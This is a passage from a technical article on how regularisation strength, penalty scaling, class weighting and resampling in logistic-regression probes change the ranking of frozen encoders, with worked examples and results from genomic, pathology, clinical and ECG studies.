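| 100 | 5.78 | 4.79 | 7.51 | 0.91 | 5 of 5 |

At $C=0.01$ the weight on the second feature is negative, because the positives have a lower average on that feature than the negatives. At $C=100$ it is strongly positive, because only that feature distinguishes point 2, a positive at (1, 2), from point 3, a negative at (1, 1). The boundary turns by about 58 degrees between the top and bottom rows.

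If point 2 is a typical positive, the probes in the top two rows underfit, but if it was mislabelled, the probes in the bottom two rows overfit, because one wrong label has turned their boundary a long way. The training data are not enough to tell which is the case, so researchers usually choose $C$ on validation data.

### The same C with fewer labels

Scikit-learn's objective sums the losses, so the data term grows with the number of examples $n$ while the penalty does not. For an unweighted probe, the penalty therefore has a coefficient of $1/(Cn)$ relative to the average loss. At $C=1$, this coefficient is 0.002 for 500 examples and 0.2 for a 1% subset of five examples, which makes the penalty a hundred times as strong on the subset.

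Suppose the full dataset has 100 copies of each of the five points, and the 1% subset has one copy of each. With $C=1$, the probe trained on the full set has the weights in the $C=100$ row of the table above and classifies every point correctly. The probe trained on the subset has the weights in the $C=1$ row and misclassifies point 2. The subset would give the same probe as the full set only if $C$ were raised to 100. On ImageNet, $C=1$ gives a regularisation coefficient of about 0.0000008 with all 1.28 million images and 0.00008 with 1% of them.

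This is not necessarily a flaw. An L2 penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $C$. That assumption need not change as more data arrive, although the data come to outweigh it. According to scikit-learn's *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs*, a worked example for support vector machines (linear classifiers with a different loss but the same $C$), theory favours a constant L2 penalty as the sample grows. The example trains on 30%, 50% and 70% of 100 simulated data points with 300 features, of which five are informative. The best value of $C$ was about equally stable whether or not it was rescaled for sample size. But the sample size varied only by a factor of 2.3, so this is weak evidence about a hundredfold change.

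Probes written in deep-learning libraries often average the loss and add a fixed weight decay instead. The strength of the penalty relative to the average loss then stays the same at every sample size, which is equivalent to dividing $C$ by 100 when there are 100 times as many examples. If two papers plot accuracy against the share of labels used, one under each convention, their regularisation strengths can therefore match at only one point on the curve.

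### Separable data and the maximum margin

Training data are *linearly separable* if some hyperplane has all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other. The line $x_1+x_2=2.5$ separates the five points. Separability is common in probing because embeddings have many dimensions and labels are scarce. A probe with $d$ features and an intercept has $d+1$ parameters. With at most that many training examples, it can fit any target scores exactly, provided no example is an exact combination of the others. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) makes the same point with an explicit formula for a separating weight vector when features far outnumber examples.

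A linear probe can perfectly separate even randomly labelled examples. With twice as many examples as free parameters, it can still separate coin-flip labels about half the time. The smallest task in the fMRI study by Ye and colleagues has about 138 training participants, and the encoders produce 128 to 768 features, so a probe on any of them could almost certainly fit the training labels perfectly, whether true or shuffled. Training accuracy then carries no information about the encoder, and the penalty largely determines which of the many perfect separators the probe learns.

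Without a penalty, no best probe exists on separable data. If $w$ and $b$ separate the classes, doubling both moves every predicted probability closer to the correct label and lowers the loss on every example. The total loss approaches zero only as the weights go to infinity.

The direction of the weights does converge, however. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (2003) that as the penalty vanishes, the direction approaches that of the *maximum-margin* separator, the one whose distance to the nearest training example is largest. They compare two unit-length separators with margins $m_1>m_2$, both scaled up by a factor $t$. For large $t$ the loss on an example is close to $e^{-t\times\text{margin}}$, so the wider-margin separator's total loss over $n$ examples is at most about $n e^{-tm_1}$, while the other's is at least about $e^{-tm_2}$ from its nearest example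 alone. The wider-margin separator therefore has the lower loss once $t$ exceeds $\log(n)/(m_1-m_2)$, which is about 69 for 1,000 examples and margins that differ by 0.1. Only a weak penalty permits weights that long. In the five-point example, the limiting direction is (1, 1), and the fit at $C=100$ is still about five degrees from it.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on a probe with no penalty also converges to a maximum-margin direction, because the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient. Convergence is extremely slow. After $t$ steps the loss has fallen roughly as $1/t$, but the distance to the limiting direction has fallen only as $1/\log t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that distance. In practice, training an unpenalised probe on separable data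 therefore ends before the direction converges, and this early stopping acts as a form of regularisation. Soudry and colleagues also note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can converge to a different direction.

Removing regularisation pushes the probe towards a boundary that depends only on the few training examples nearest to it, so it is not a neutral setting for comparing encoders. Whether that boundary predicts well has to be tested. Rosset and colleagues thought that statistical intuition and some experiments favoured regularised models, but they had also seen maximum-margin classifiers do reasonably well without overfitting. The effect also depends on the metric. As the weights grow along a fixed direction, the log loss on misclassified test examples increases without limit, but AUROC stays the same.

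Scores often level off at large $C$, where the penalty is weak. *SLICES* (2026), a benchmark of encoders for intensive-care records, tried 17 penalty strengths. Of the 135 selected logistic probes, 6 had the weakest penalty, on a flat part of the curve where weakening it further changes little.

### Why width matters

Suppose encoder B outputs every feature of encoder A $k$ times. The two embeddings contain the same information, but a probe on B can split each weight $w_j$ equally among the $k$ copies, which reduces the sum of squares from $w_j^2$ to $k(w_j/k)^2=w_j^2/k$. This makes the penalty $k$ times weaker, which has the same effect as multiplying $C$ by $k$. Standardisation does not help, because every copy still has the same variance. For example, if A has 1,024 features and B has four copies of each, setting $C=1$ for both gives the probe on B the same fit as a probe on A with $C=4$.

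Features from real encoders are often highly correlated, which has a similar effect to copying features exactly. If the additional features are noise, the wider embedding has more ways to fit the training labels by chance, so $C$ should also be smaller. If they carry new information about the label, the best $C$ could be higher or lower.

The number of features is a poor guide to how many directions an embedding uses. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measured the *effective rank* of the embeddings inside TabPFNv2, a network that predicts labels for rows of a table. Effective rank is roughly the number of equally strong directions that would give the same spread of variance. Every layer has 192 features, but the effective rank was about 40 in the first two layers and about 10 in the third.

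The effect of a strong penalty also depends on how the embeddings' variance is spread across directions. Ye and colleagues give the formula for ridge regression, which combines the L2 penalty with a squared-error loss. In a direction where the embeddings have variance $\mu$, a penalty $\lambda$ removes on average a share $\lambda/(\mu+\lambda)$ of the true coefficient. For $\lambda=0.1$, that share is 9% where the variance is 1 and 91% where it is 0.01. The penalty therefore removes a similar share in every direction when the variance is evenly spread, but nearly all of the coefficient in the weak directions when a few others dominate. Ye and colleagues caution that an even spread does not by itself add information about any task.

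A shared default such as $C=1$ therefore may not regularise the probe equally strongly for every encoder. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), a study of encoders for particle-detector data, used $C=1$ in its linear support vector machines for every architecture, training task and dataset. All its embeddings had 512 standardised features, so they did not differ in width or total variance. Standardising does not remove differences in correlation between features, however, so $C=1$ could still suit one architecture better than another.

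The best value can also be far from 1. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of electroencephalogram (EEG) encoders, 45 of 120 tuned probes ended up with either the smallest or the largest value in a grid from 0.0001 to 100.

### Tying the penalty to width and class count

Some researchers replace the fixed $C$ with a formula. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023) introduced UNI, an encoder for microscope images of tissue, and compared it with three others by linear probing. For an embedding with $M$ features and a task with $K$ classes, the penalty coefficient was

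$$\lambda=\frac{100}{MK}.$$

The paper says the self-supervised learning community recommends this practice. With two classes, it gives 0.065 for CTransPath (768 features), 0.049 for a ResNet-50 (1,024 features) and 0.012 for REMEDIS (4,096 features).

A probe with $M$ features and $K$ classes has $MK$ weights, so setting $\lambda = 100/(MK)$ makes the penalty 100 times the mean squared weight. Using this rule means assuming that a fair comparison applies the same penalty to every encoder for a given mean squared weight, regardless of the number of weights. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the variance of each class's score is the sum of that class's squared weights. A 4,096-feature probe can therefore have four times the score variance of a 1,024-feature probe for the same penalty.

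That is the opposite of what correlated features need. Duplicating features $k$ times already makes the penalty $k$ times weaker, and the rule then divides it by $k$ again. REMEDIS is 5.3 times as wide as CTransPath, so if its additional features were all redundant and on the same scale, its effective penalty would be about 28 times weaker than CTransPath's. The two would be equal only if the features' standard deviations shrank in inverse proportion to the width, and the formula does not include feature scale.

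More classes mean more weight vectors to penalise, and dividing the penalty by the number of classes, $K$, compensates for that. But with a fixed number of images, more classes also mean fewer images per class, which is a reason to regularise more rather than less.

The formula is also ambiguous unless the loss is specified as a sum or an average. With 1,024 features, two classes and a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, the formula is equivalent to $C\approx20$ if the loss is summed and $C\approx0.002$ if it is averaged over 10,000 images.

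The rule needs no validation set, and nobody can tune it in favour of their own encoder. The UNI study also reported results from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weight penalty, so readers can check whether an encoder's advantage depends on the rule. But little supports the idea that the rule makes the penalty equally suitable for encoders of different widths.

### A gap that survived every C

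How much regularisation strength matters for a comparison depends on the size of the gap between the representations. Biloš and colleagues used linear probes to find where in TabPFNv2 the class labels become linearly readable. With $C=1$, mean accuracy jumped between layers 8 and 9. To test whether the jump depended on the penalty, they refitted the probes at five values of $C$ on 45 datasets with five random seeds, for a total of 14,625 fits.

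| Layer | $C=0.01$ | $C=0.1$ | $C=1$ | $C=10$ | $C=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.483 | 0.481 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.460 |
| 9 | 0.804 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| 10 | 0.802 | 0.795 | 0.790 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| 11 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.609 |

The jump was between 0.291 and 0.321 at every $C$. Changing $C$ moved layer 8's score by at most 0.023 and layer 9's by at most 0.033, which is too little to close the gap. Layer 10 scored highest from $C=0.1$ upwards. Layer 9 scored highest at $C=0.01$, but its lead of 0.002 is too small to mean much.

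At nearly every layer, accuracy was highest at $C=0.01$, the strongest penalty tried, rather than at the default $C=1$. Biloš and colleagues were right that the default was good enough to locate the jump, but someone comparing layers 9 and 10 would have reason to tune $C$.

### Eleven genomic models at five values of C

Encoders from different laboratories often score much closer together than layers 8 and 9 do. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) compared 40 DNA sequence models on 100 classification tasks using logistic regression on frozen embeddings. To check how far the results depended on regularisation, they varied $C$ from 0.01 to 100 in tenfold steps for 11 models on 13 tasks, one from each task category. They did this with one labelled example per class, with ten per class, and with the full training data, keeping the solver, feature normalisation, data splits and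 seeds the same.

Their metric is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. They ranked the models at each of five values of $C$ and compared the ten pairs of rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is based on squared differences in rank, whereas Kendall's is based on counting pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same or opposite order.

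| Training data | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example per class | 0.993 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Ten examples per class | 0.805 | 0.582 | 0.982 |
| All examples | 0.766 | 0.436 | 0.955 |

With one example per class, the 11 models ranked in the same order at $C=0.1$, 1, 10 and 100. The ranking at $C=0.01$ had a correlation of 0.982 with that order, which means two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. Ledneva and colleagues conclude that representation quality, rather than the penalty, determines rankings in this regime.

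The stability has a simpler explanation in tasks with two classes. The probe's errors on the two training examples must cancel, so the formula for $w$ reduces to a multiple of $x_1-x_0$, and the boundary lies exactly halfway between the examples. Changing $C$ alters the length of $w$ but none of the predicted classes. With any encoder, the probe assigns each new sequence to the class of the nearer training example. The near-perfect stability is therefore mostly a property of logistic regression on two points. In tasks with more classes, such as species classification, $C$ can have some effect on the predictions.

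With ten examples per class, changing $C$ tenfold left the rankings fairly similar, with correlations from 0.900 to 0.982. Between $C=0.01$ and $C=100$ the correlation was 0.582, so a model's rank typically moved by about three places out of 11. The rankings varied most with the full training data, the setting for GENEB's main leaderboard, where the lowest correlation was 0.436. Ledneva and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to extreme values of $C$ and regard the rankings as stable for typical ones. But which values are extreme depends on the embedding, because wide, redundant features or a large feature scale can make a nominal $C=1$ act like a value many times larger.

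The average hides large differences between models. With all the training data, their mean scores over the 13 tasks ranged as follows:

| Model | Highest MCC | Lowest MCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LucaOne | 0.614 | 0.415 | 0.199 |
| GENERator-eukaryote-3B | 0.603 | 0.572 | 0.031 |
| GENERator-eukaryote-1.2B | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.021 |
| GenomeOcean-4B | 0.557 | 0.517 | 0.040 |
| Omni-DNA-1B | 0.550 | 0.483 | 0.067 |
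| GenomeOcean-500M | 0.537 | 0.523 | 0.014 |
| GENA-LM-large-T2T | 0.529 | 0.477 | 0.053 |
| MutBERT | 0.527 | 0.452 | 0.076 |
| NT-v2-50M-MS | 0.512 | 0.404 | 0.108 |
| GROVER | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.017 |
| HyenaDNA-large-1M | 0.462 | 0.318 | 0.144 |

Changing $C$ alone can reverse the order of models, as LucaOne shows. Its best score, 0.614, is higher than any other model's best, so it ranks first at that $C$ and would probably also rank first on a leaderboard that tuned $C$ for each model. Its worst score, 0.415, is below the worst scores of eight other models, so a leaderboard that used that $C$ for every model would rank it ninth or lower. In the main protocol it came third, with 0.573.

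Other conclusions hold at every $C$ tested. Both GENERator models score higher at their worst $C$ than any of the eight models listed below them does at its best, so none of the eight would overtake them even if $C$ were chosen separately for each model from this grid. The sharp drop in performance with fewer labels also appeared at every $C$. Across all 40 models in the main protocol, mean MCC fell from 0.488 with the full data to 0.253 with ten examples per class and 0.106 with one.

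Ledneva and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on the same 11 models and 13 tasks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973, so replacing the probe changed the order far less than the most disruptive change in $C$ did.

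## Weighting the classes

A probe's training objective multiplies each example's loss by a weight $s_i$, which has been 1 in the calculations so far. Analysts often raise this weight for rare classes, because an unweighted probe for a rare condition seldom predicts a probability above one half and so labels almost everyone negative. With two classes, plentiful labels and a weak penalty, class weighting does little more than add a constant to every score. This shift can change which encoder has the highest accuracy, but not which has the highest AUROC. With few labels or a strong penalty, weighting can change the encoders' ranking on any metric.

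### Balanced and square-root weights

Suppose the training set has $n$ examples in $K$ classes, with $n_k$ examples in class $k$. Balanced weighting gives every example of class $k$ the weight

$$s_k = \frac{n}{K\,n_k}.$$

Each class then has a total weight of $n/K$, and the weights still add up to $n$. If 2% of the examples in a binary task are positive, each positive has a weight of 1/(2 × 0.02) = 25 and each negative has a weight of 1/(2 × 0.98) ≈ 0.51, so one positive counts as much as 49 negatives.

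Square-root weighting is milder than balanced weighting. It makes each class's weight inversely proportional to the square root of its frequency. When 2% of examples are positive, this reduces the ratio of the positive weight to the negative weight from 49 to 7. The positives then have 12.5% of the total weight, compared with 2% without weighting and 50% with balanced weights. The intensive-care benchmark SLICES uses square-root weights.

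### Why the intercept shifts by log 49

Take all the inputs that share an embedding $x$, and let $\eta$ be the proportion of them that are positive. If the probe predicts the probability $p$ for these inputs, their average weighted loss is

$$-s_1\,\eta\log p \;-\; s_0\,(1-\eta)\log(1-p),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the weights of positives and negatives. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero and taking logs gives

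$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \log\frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

The log-odds of the best prediction are therefore the true log-odds plus the same constant for every input. If the logistic model is correct, the true log-odds are $w^\top x + b$ for some $w$ and $b$, and $w^\top x + (b + \log 49)$ minimises the weighted loss. Weighting leaves the slopes $w$ unchanged and raises the intercept by about 3.9, or by 1.95 with square-root weights. A probe fitted to plenty of data with a negligible penalty comes close to this solution. It predicts a 50% risk for a patient whose true risk is 2%, and an 84% risk for one whose true risk is 10%.

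Experiments with random oversampling test this result, because duplicating a positive has the same effect on the loss as raising its weight. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated 24 settings 2,000 times each and fitted logistic regressions with and without resampling to equal class sizes. They measured the *calibration intercept*, the constant that must be added to a model's predicted log-odds to match the outcomes in test data, which is negative if the predictions are too high. For positive rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, the derivation predicts intercepts of −4.6, −2.2 and −0.85 after resampling. The median intercepts after resampling were at most −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7, respectively. Without resampling, the medians stayed between −0.05 and 0.03.

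The result also holds on patient data. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets after resampling to equal class sizes. The table shows four of their logistic regressions. The *calibration slope* is the factor by which the predicted log-odds must be multiplied to correct them, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

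| Task | Positives | Expected change in intercept | Intercept, original data | Intercept, oversampled | Slope, original data | Slope, oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| The same, with a genetic score | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.15 | −2.12 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Raised ketones in type 1 diabetes | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
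| Diabetes in Pima women | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.61 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Every intercept change was within 0.2 of the expected change, and the slopes barely changed except in the ketone task, which has the second-smallest dataset. In both coronary models, AUROC was the same to two decimal places before and after oversampling.

A fifth logistic regression, for cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes, looks like an exception because its intercept barely changed, from −3.30 on the original data to −3.29 after oversampling. Since 2.7% of people died, the expected shift is −3.58. The original model may already have used balanced class weights, in which case oversampling would have had no further effect.

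### When the slopes change too

If the true log-odds are not a linear function of the features, no probe fits everywhere, and the weights influence where it fits best. Suppose the probe's log-odds at some $x$ are slightly off. The resulting increase in loss is proportional to $\eta(1-\eta)$ without weights. Class weights multiply it by

$$\frac{s_1 s_0}{s_1\eta + s_0(1-\eta)}.$$

In the 2% task this factor is 1 where the true probability is 50%, about 13 where it is 2%, and close to 25 where it is near zero. Balanced weights therefore make the probe fit low-risk inputs more closely and high-risk ones less closely. If one feature separates patients at 0.1% risk from those at 2%, and another separates those at 10% from those at 50%, balanced weights make the probe rely more on the first feature, which rotates the decision boundary and changes the ranking of patients.

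A strong penalty also makes the slopes depend on the class weights. At a tiny $C$, as the previous section showed, the weight vector is proportional to $C\,n\,\pi(1-\pi)$ times the difference between the class means, where $\pi$ is the share of positives. With class weights, $\pi$ becomes the positives' share of the total weight. Balancing raises it from 0.02 to 0.5 and makes $\pi(1-\pi)$ 12.8 times as large, which has the same effect on the weight vector as multiplying $C$ by 12.8. At a moderate $C$, where the direction of the boundary depends on $C$, balancing can therefore turn the boundary simply by weakening the regularisation. A comparison of weighted and unweighted probes at $C=1$ mixes this effect with that of reweighting the classes.

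The slopes are unstable when there are few positives. In a training set of 500 with ten positives, balancing raises each positive's share of the total weight from 0.2% to 5%, so a single mislabelled positive can change the boundary's direction a lot. Even when the logistic model is correct, weighting makes the slopes less precise in large samples.

### Separable classes

On separable classes with a negligible penalty, the class weights lose their influence on the boundary as the weight vector grows. Let $t$ be the length of the weight vector and $m_i$ the distance of example $i$ from the boundary on its correct side. For large $t$, the example's weighted loss is approximately

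$$s_i\,e^{-t m_i} \;=\; e^{-t\left(m_i - \frac{\log s_i}{t}\right)}.$$

Increasing an example's weight by a factor of 49 thus has the same effect as moving it $3.9/t$ closer to the boundary. This distance is 0.39 when $t$ is 10 and 0.004 when $t$ is 1,000. As $t$ grows without bound, the probe therefore approaches the same maximum-margin separator whatever the class weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained an unpenalised logistic regression and a small neural network on separable points in two dimensions. Class weights moved the boundaries early in training, but after many epochs the boundaries for different weights looked alike. With an L2 penalty, the weights kept some of their effect, and both models assigned less of the plane to the down-weighted class.

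Byrd and Lipton then trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, using 17 weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the weighting had little effect, even though the relative weights spanned a 65,536-fold range. The weights had no clear relation to the share of test images that the network called dogs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed about a test image, while networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Byrd and Lipton represented each weighting by a majority vote over nine seeds, which removes some of the noise.

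They objected to relying on the penalty to restore the effect of the weights, because the analyst has no principled way to choose a penalty that gives the intended weighting. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) replied with a theory of these findings in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, based on margins and on the solutions that gradient descent favours. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still affect generalisation after a finite number of training steps, through the margin and through the balance between the training and target distributions.

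Most probes have a penalty or stop after a finite number of steps, so class weights still affect them. The size of the effect depends on $C$. With a small dataset and wide embeddings, the training classes are almost always separable, and balanced weights may change the boundary considerably at $C=0.01$ but hardly at all at $C=10{,}000$.

### The effect on each metric

Shifting only the intercept leaves the probe's ranking of examples unchanged but moves some of their predicted probabilities across the 50% cut-off. In the task with 2% positives, a probe trained with balanced weights classifies an example as positive whenever its true probability of being positive exceeds 2%.

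- *Accuracy* usually falls, because many negatives have a true probability above 2%.
- *Balanced accuracy* usually rises. If the model is correct, a cut-off at the base rate gives the highest balanced accuracy the probe can reach.
- *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can go either way, since the probe finds more positives but also raises more false alarms.
- *Calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, gets worse, because the predicted probabilities are far too high.
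- *AUROC* and *AUPRC* do not change.

Multiplying all the slopes by the same positive number also preserves the ranking, so AUROC and AUPRC stay the same while calibration changes. If the slopes change by different factors, the decision boundary rotates and every metric can change.

Two encoders can swap places on accuracy while keeping their order on AUROC. Consider a test set of two positives and eight negatives. The unweighted probes give these scores:

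| Encoder | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, −0.5 | −1.0, −1.1, −1.2, and five at −3.0 |
| B | −0.2, −1.6 | −1.5, and seven at −1.7 |

If the training set also has 20% positives, balancing the classes gives each positive four times the weight of a negative. If this changes only the intercept, it adds log 4 ≈ 1.39 to every score, which moves three of A's negatives above zero but none of B's.

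| Metric | A, unweighted | B, unweighted | A, balanced | B, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Mean predicted probability | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Encoder A is ahead by ten points of accuracy with unweighted probes but behind by twenty with balanced ones, and the F1 comparison also reverses. A ranks patients better throughout. The results reverse because A's probe gives three healthy patients a risk between 20% and 30%, between the two cut-offs.

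Accuracy and AUROC can also disagree about which real encoders are better. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on retinal photographs. In linear probes for glaucoma, encoders trained on eye images with text had an average accuracy of 0.721, against 0.717 for general image-text encoders. On AUROC, the general encoders led by 0.745 to 0.719. A small change of cut-off could reverse the 0.004 accuracy gap. But the eye-specific encoders also led by 0.527 to 0.474 on AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, so the two groups must also differ in how they rank patients.

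A study can choose metrics that a pure intercept shift does not affect. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin et al., 2026) used balanced weights for all its probes, chose $C$ by AUROC, and reported AUROC along with F1 at the cut-off that maximised F1. Shifting the intercept would shift that cut-off by the same amount and leave both scores unchanged, so balanced weights could affect the study's comparison of encoders only by changing the slopes.

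In a probe with three or more mutually exclusive classes, raising one intercept can change the AUROC computed from a class's probabilities, even if all the slopes stay the same. Each class's probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so the change can reorder the examples. Suppose the exponentials of the three class scores are 2, 1 and 4 for one image and 3, 5 and 1 for another. The first class has a probability of 0.29 for the first image and 0.33 for the second. If weighting raises the second class's intercept enough to multiply its exponential by ten, these probabilities become 0.13 and 0.06, and the order reverses.

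### Moving the threshold instead

If weighting only shifts the intercept, a balanced probe with a 50% cut-off makes the same decisions as an unweighted probe with a cut-off at the base rate. For square-root weights in the 2% task, the matching cut-off for the unweighted probe is 12.5%. Unlike weighting, lowering the cut-off does not distort the predicted probabilities.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared resampling with lowering the cut-off, using data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. Without resampling, logistic regression with a 50% cut-off detected 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones. They then either lowered the cut-off to 19.2%, the malignancy rate in the training data, or resampled the data and kept the 50% cut-off. Both approaches detected more malignant tumours (69% to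 75%) but correctly classified fewer benign ones (74% to 78%). AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every method, but the resampled models overestimated risk, with calibration intercepts from −1.32 to −1.50. If doctors had used these models to refer every woman with a predicted risk above 30%, the harm from unnecessary referrals would have outweighed the benefit, by the study's measure of clinical utility.

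A cut-off also implies a judgement about how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each necessary one. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain, treating everyone above a 10% risk means accepting up to nine. Balanced weights in the 2% task imply accepting up to 49, a number determined by the class frequencies alone, whatever the disease or the treatment.

An analyst who has already fitted a balanced probe can subtract $\log(s_1/s_0)$ from its intercept, which undoes a pure shift. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* proposes a similar correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In its simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, the corrected models generally did better than the uncorrected ones, whose calibration was very poor. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues instead re-estimated the intercept on the original training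 data, which brought the median calibration intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03 in nearly every setting. They point out that rebalancing and then recalibrating is worthwhile only if rebalancing improves discrimination, which it did not do in their study.

### Resampling

Random oversampling duplicates positives until the classes are equal in size, so it resembles balanced weighting with some added randomness. It also increases the total loss. In the 2% task the training set grows to 1.96 times its original size, which has the same effect as nearly doubling $C$ in a balanced probe.

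Random undersampling discards negatives instead. In the 2% task, it discards 96% of all the data. At the same $C$, the penalty is then 25 times as strong relative to the loss as in a balanced probe. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, undersampling often lowered AUROC, most of all with few positives and many features. In the hardest setting, it left about 25 positives and 25 negatives to fit 24 features, and unpenalised logistic regression failed to converge because the classes became separable.

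Undersampling can work where weighting fails, because it removes examples near the boundary and thereby moves the maximum-margin separator. When Byrd and Lipton removed images of one class from their training set, the network assigned fewer test images to that class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

SMOTE, a third method, creates artificial positives at random points on the lines between neighbouring real ones. These points have less variance than the real positives. If the pairs were chosen at random instead of from neighbours, the variance would be two-thirds that of the real positives. The positive class therefore looks more compact than it is, which may explain why van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that SMOTE made predictions too extreme as well as too high. Subtracting a constant cannot correct this. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reaches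 the same conclusion for ensembles of decision trees, where a formula based on class frequencies corrected the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE.

The evidence for resampling is weak overall. Andersen and colleagues tested eight types of model on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. AUROC typically changed by −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE, while the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on tabular data and found that new variants of SMOTE beat the original in 79% of the decided comparisons in the papers that introduced them. Independent studies found that the gains shrank with strong models and tuned cut-offs. Intharah and colleagues recommend testing any new variant against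 class weighting and a tuned cut-off. They also estimate that 37% of applications resample the data before splitting it, which can put copies or blends of test examples into the training set.

Neither van den Goorbergh and colleagues nor Andersen and colleagues tested class weights directly. Their oversampling results should still apply to class weights in logistic regression, because oversampling and class weighting change the loss in almost the same way.

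### Does weighting change the ranking of encoders?

The closest evidence comes from Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), who varied the class balance of the probing data in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*. They compared seven sentence encoders on four yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is in the passive voice. They trained logistic regressions on 10,000 to 30,000 sentences with class ratios of 1:1, 1:5 and 1:10, and correlated the encoders' scores on the unbalanced data with those on the balanced data.

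The correlation was typically between 0.6 and 0.8 for two tasks, detecting swapped words and detecting errors in subject-verb agreement. It was typically zero for the other two, detecting the passive voice and detecting whether the subject is singular or plural. The correlations were slightly lower at 1:10 than at 1:5. Eger and colleagues kept their later datasets as balanced as they could, although they considered class balance less critical than training set size and classifier type.

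The zeros may exaggerate the disagreement. In their main analysis, Eger and colleagues set a correlation to zero if its p-value exceeded 0.2, which with seven encoders means any correlation below about 0.55. If they did the same here, a zero could be a moderate agreement that seven encoders are too few to confirm. The experiment also changed the data to ten negatives per positive. Always predicting the larger class then gives 91% accuracy, so the encoders' scores can't differ much.

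None of the probing studies cited here tests whether class weighting alone changes the ranking of the encoders, though other studies may have. Some tune it along with other settings, as Lafrance (2026) did for linear probes on frozen embeddings in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*. For binary labels with many positives, the derivations suggest that weighting should rarely change a ranking by AUROC but could easily change one by accuracy or F1. They do not establish that AUROC rankings are similarly stable when positives are few. An experiment to test this would have to retune $C$ for each weighting, because balanced weights also weaken the regularisation.

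## Choosing the settings on validation data

No single combination of standardisation, $C$ and class weights suits every encoder and label. Many studies therefore run a hyperparameter sweep, fitting the probe under several settings and keeping the one that does best on validation data. A sweep can prevent an encoder from scoring poorly just because the setting didn't suit it. However, the sweep itself requires choices, and when the validation set has only a few positives, chance largely determines which setting is selected.

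### Sixteen fits for one label

Berger and colleagues try 16 probe settings on each ECG encoder, combining standardisation (on or off), four values of $C$ (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10) and class weights (none or balanced). For complete left bundle branch block, the conduction fault from the first section, they fit 16 probes per encoder on about 17,100 training recordings, 428 of which show the fault. They compute each probe's loss on about 2,100 validation recordings, including 54 positives, and run only the probe with the lowest loss on the test set, which has another 54 positives. Because they repeat this for every label, the same encoder may end up with standardised features and $C=0.01$ for one label and raw features and $C=10$ for the next.

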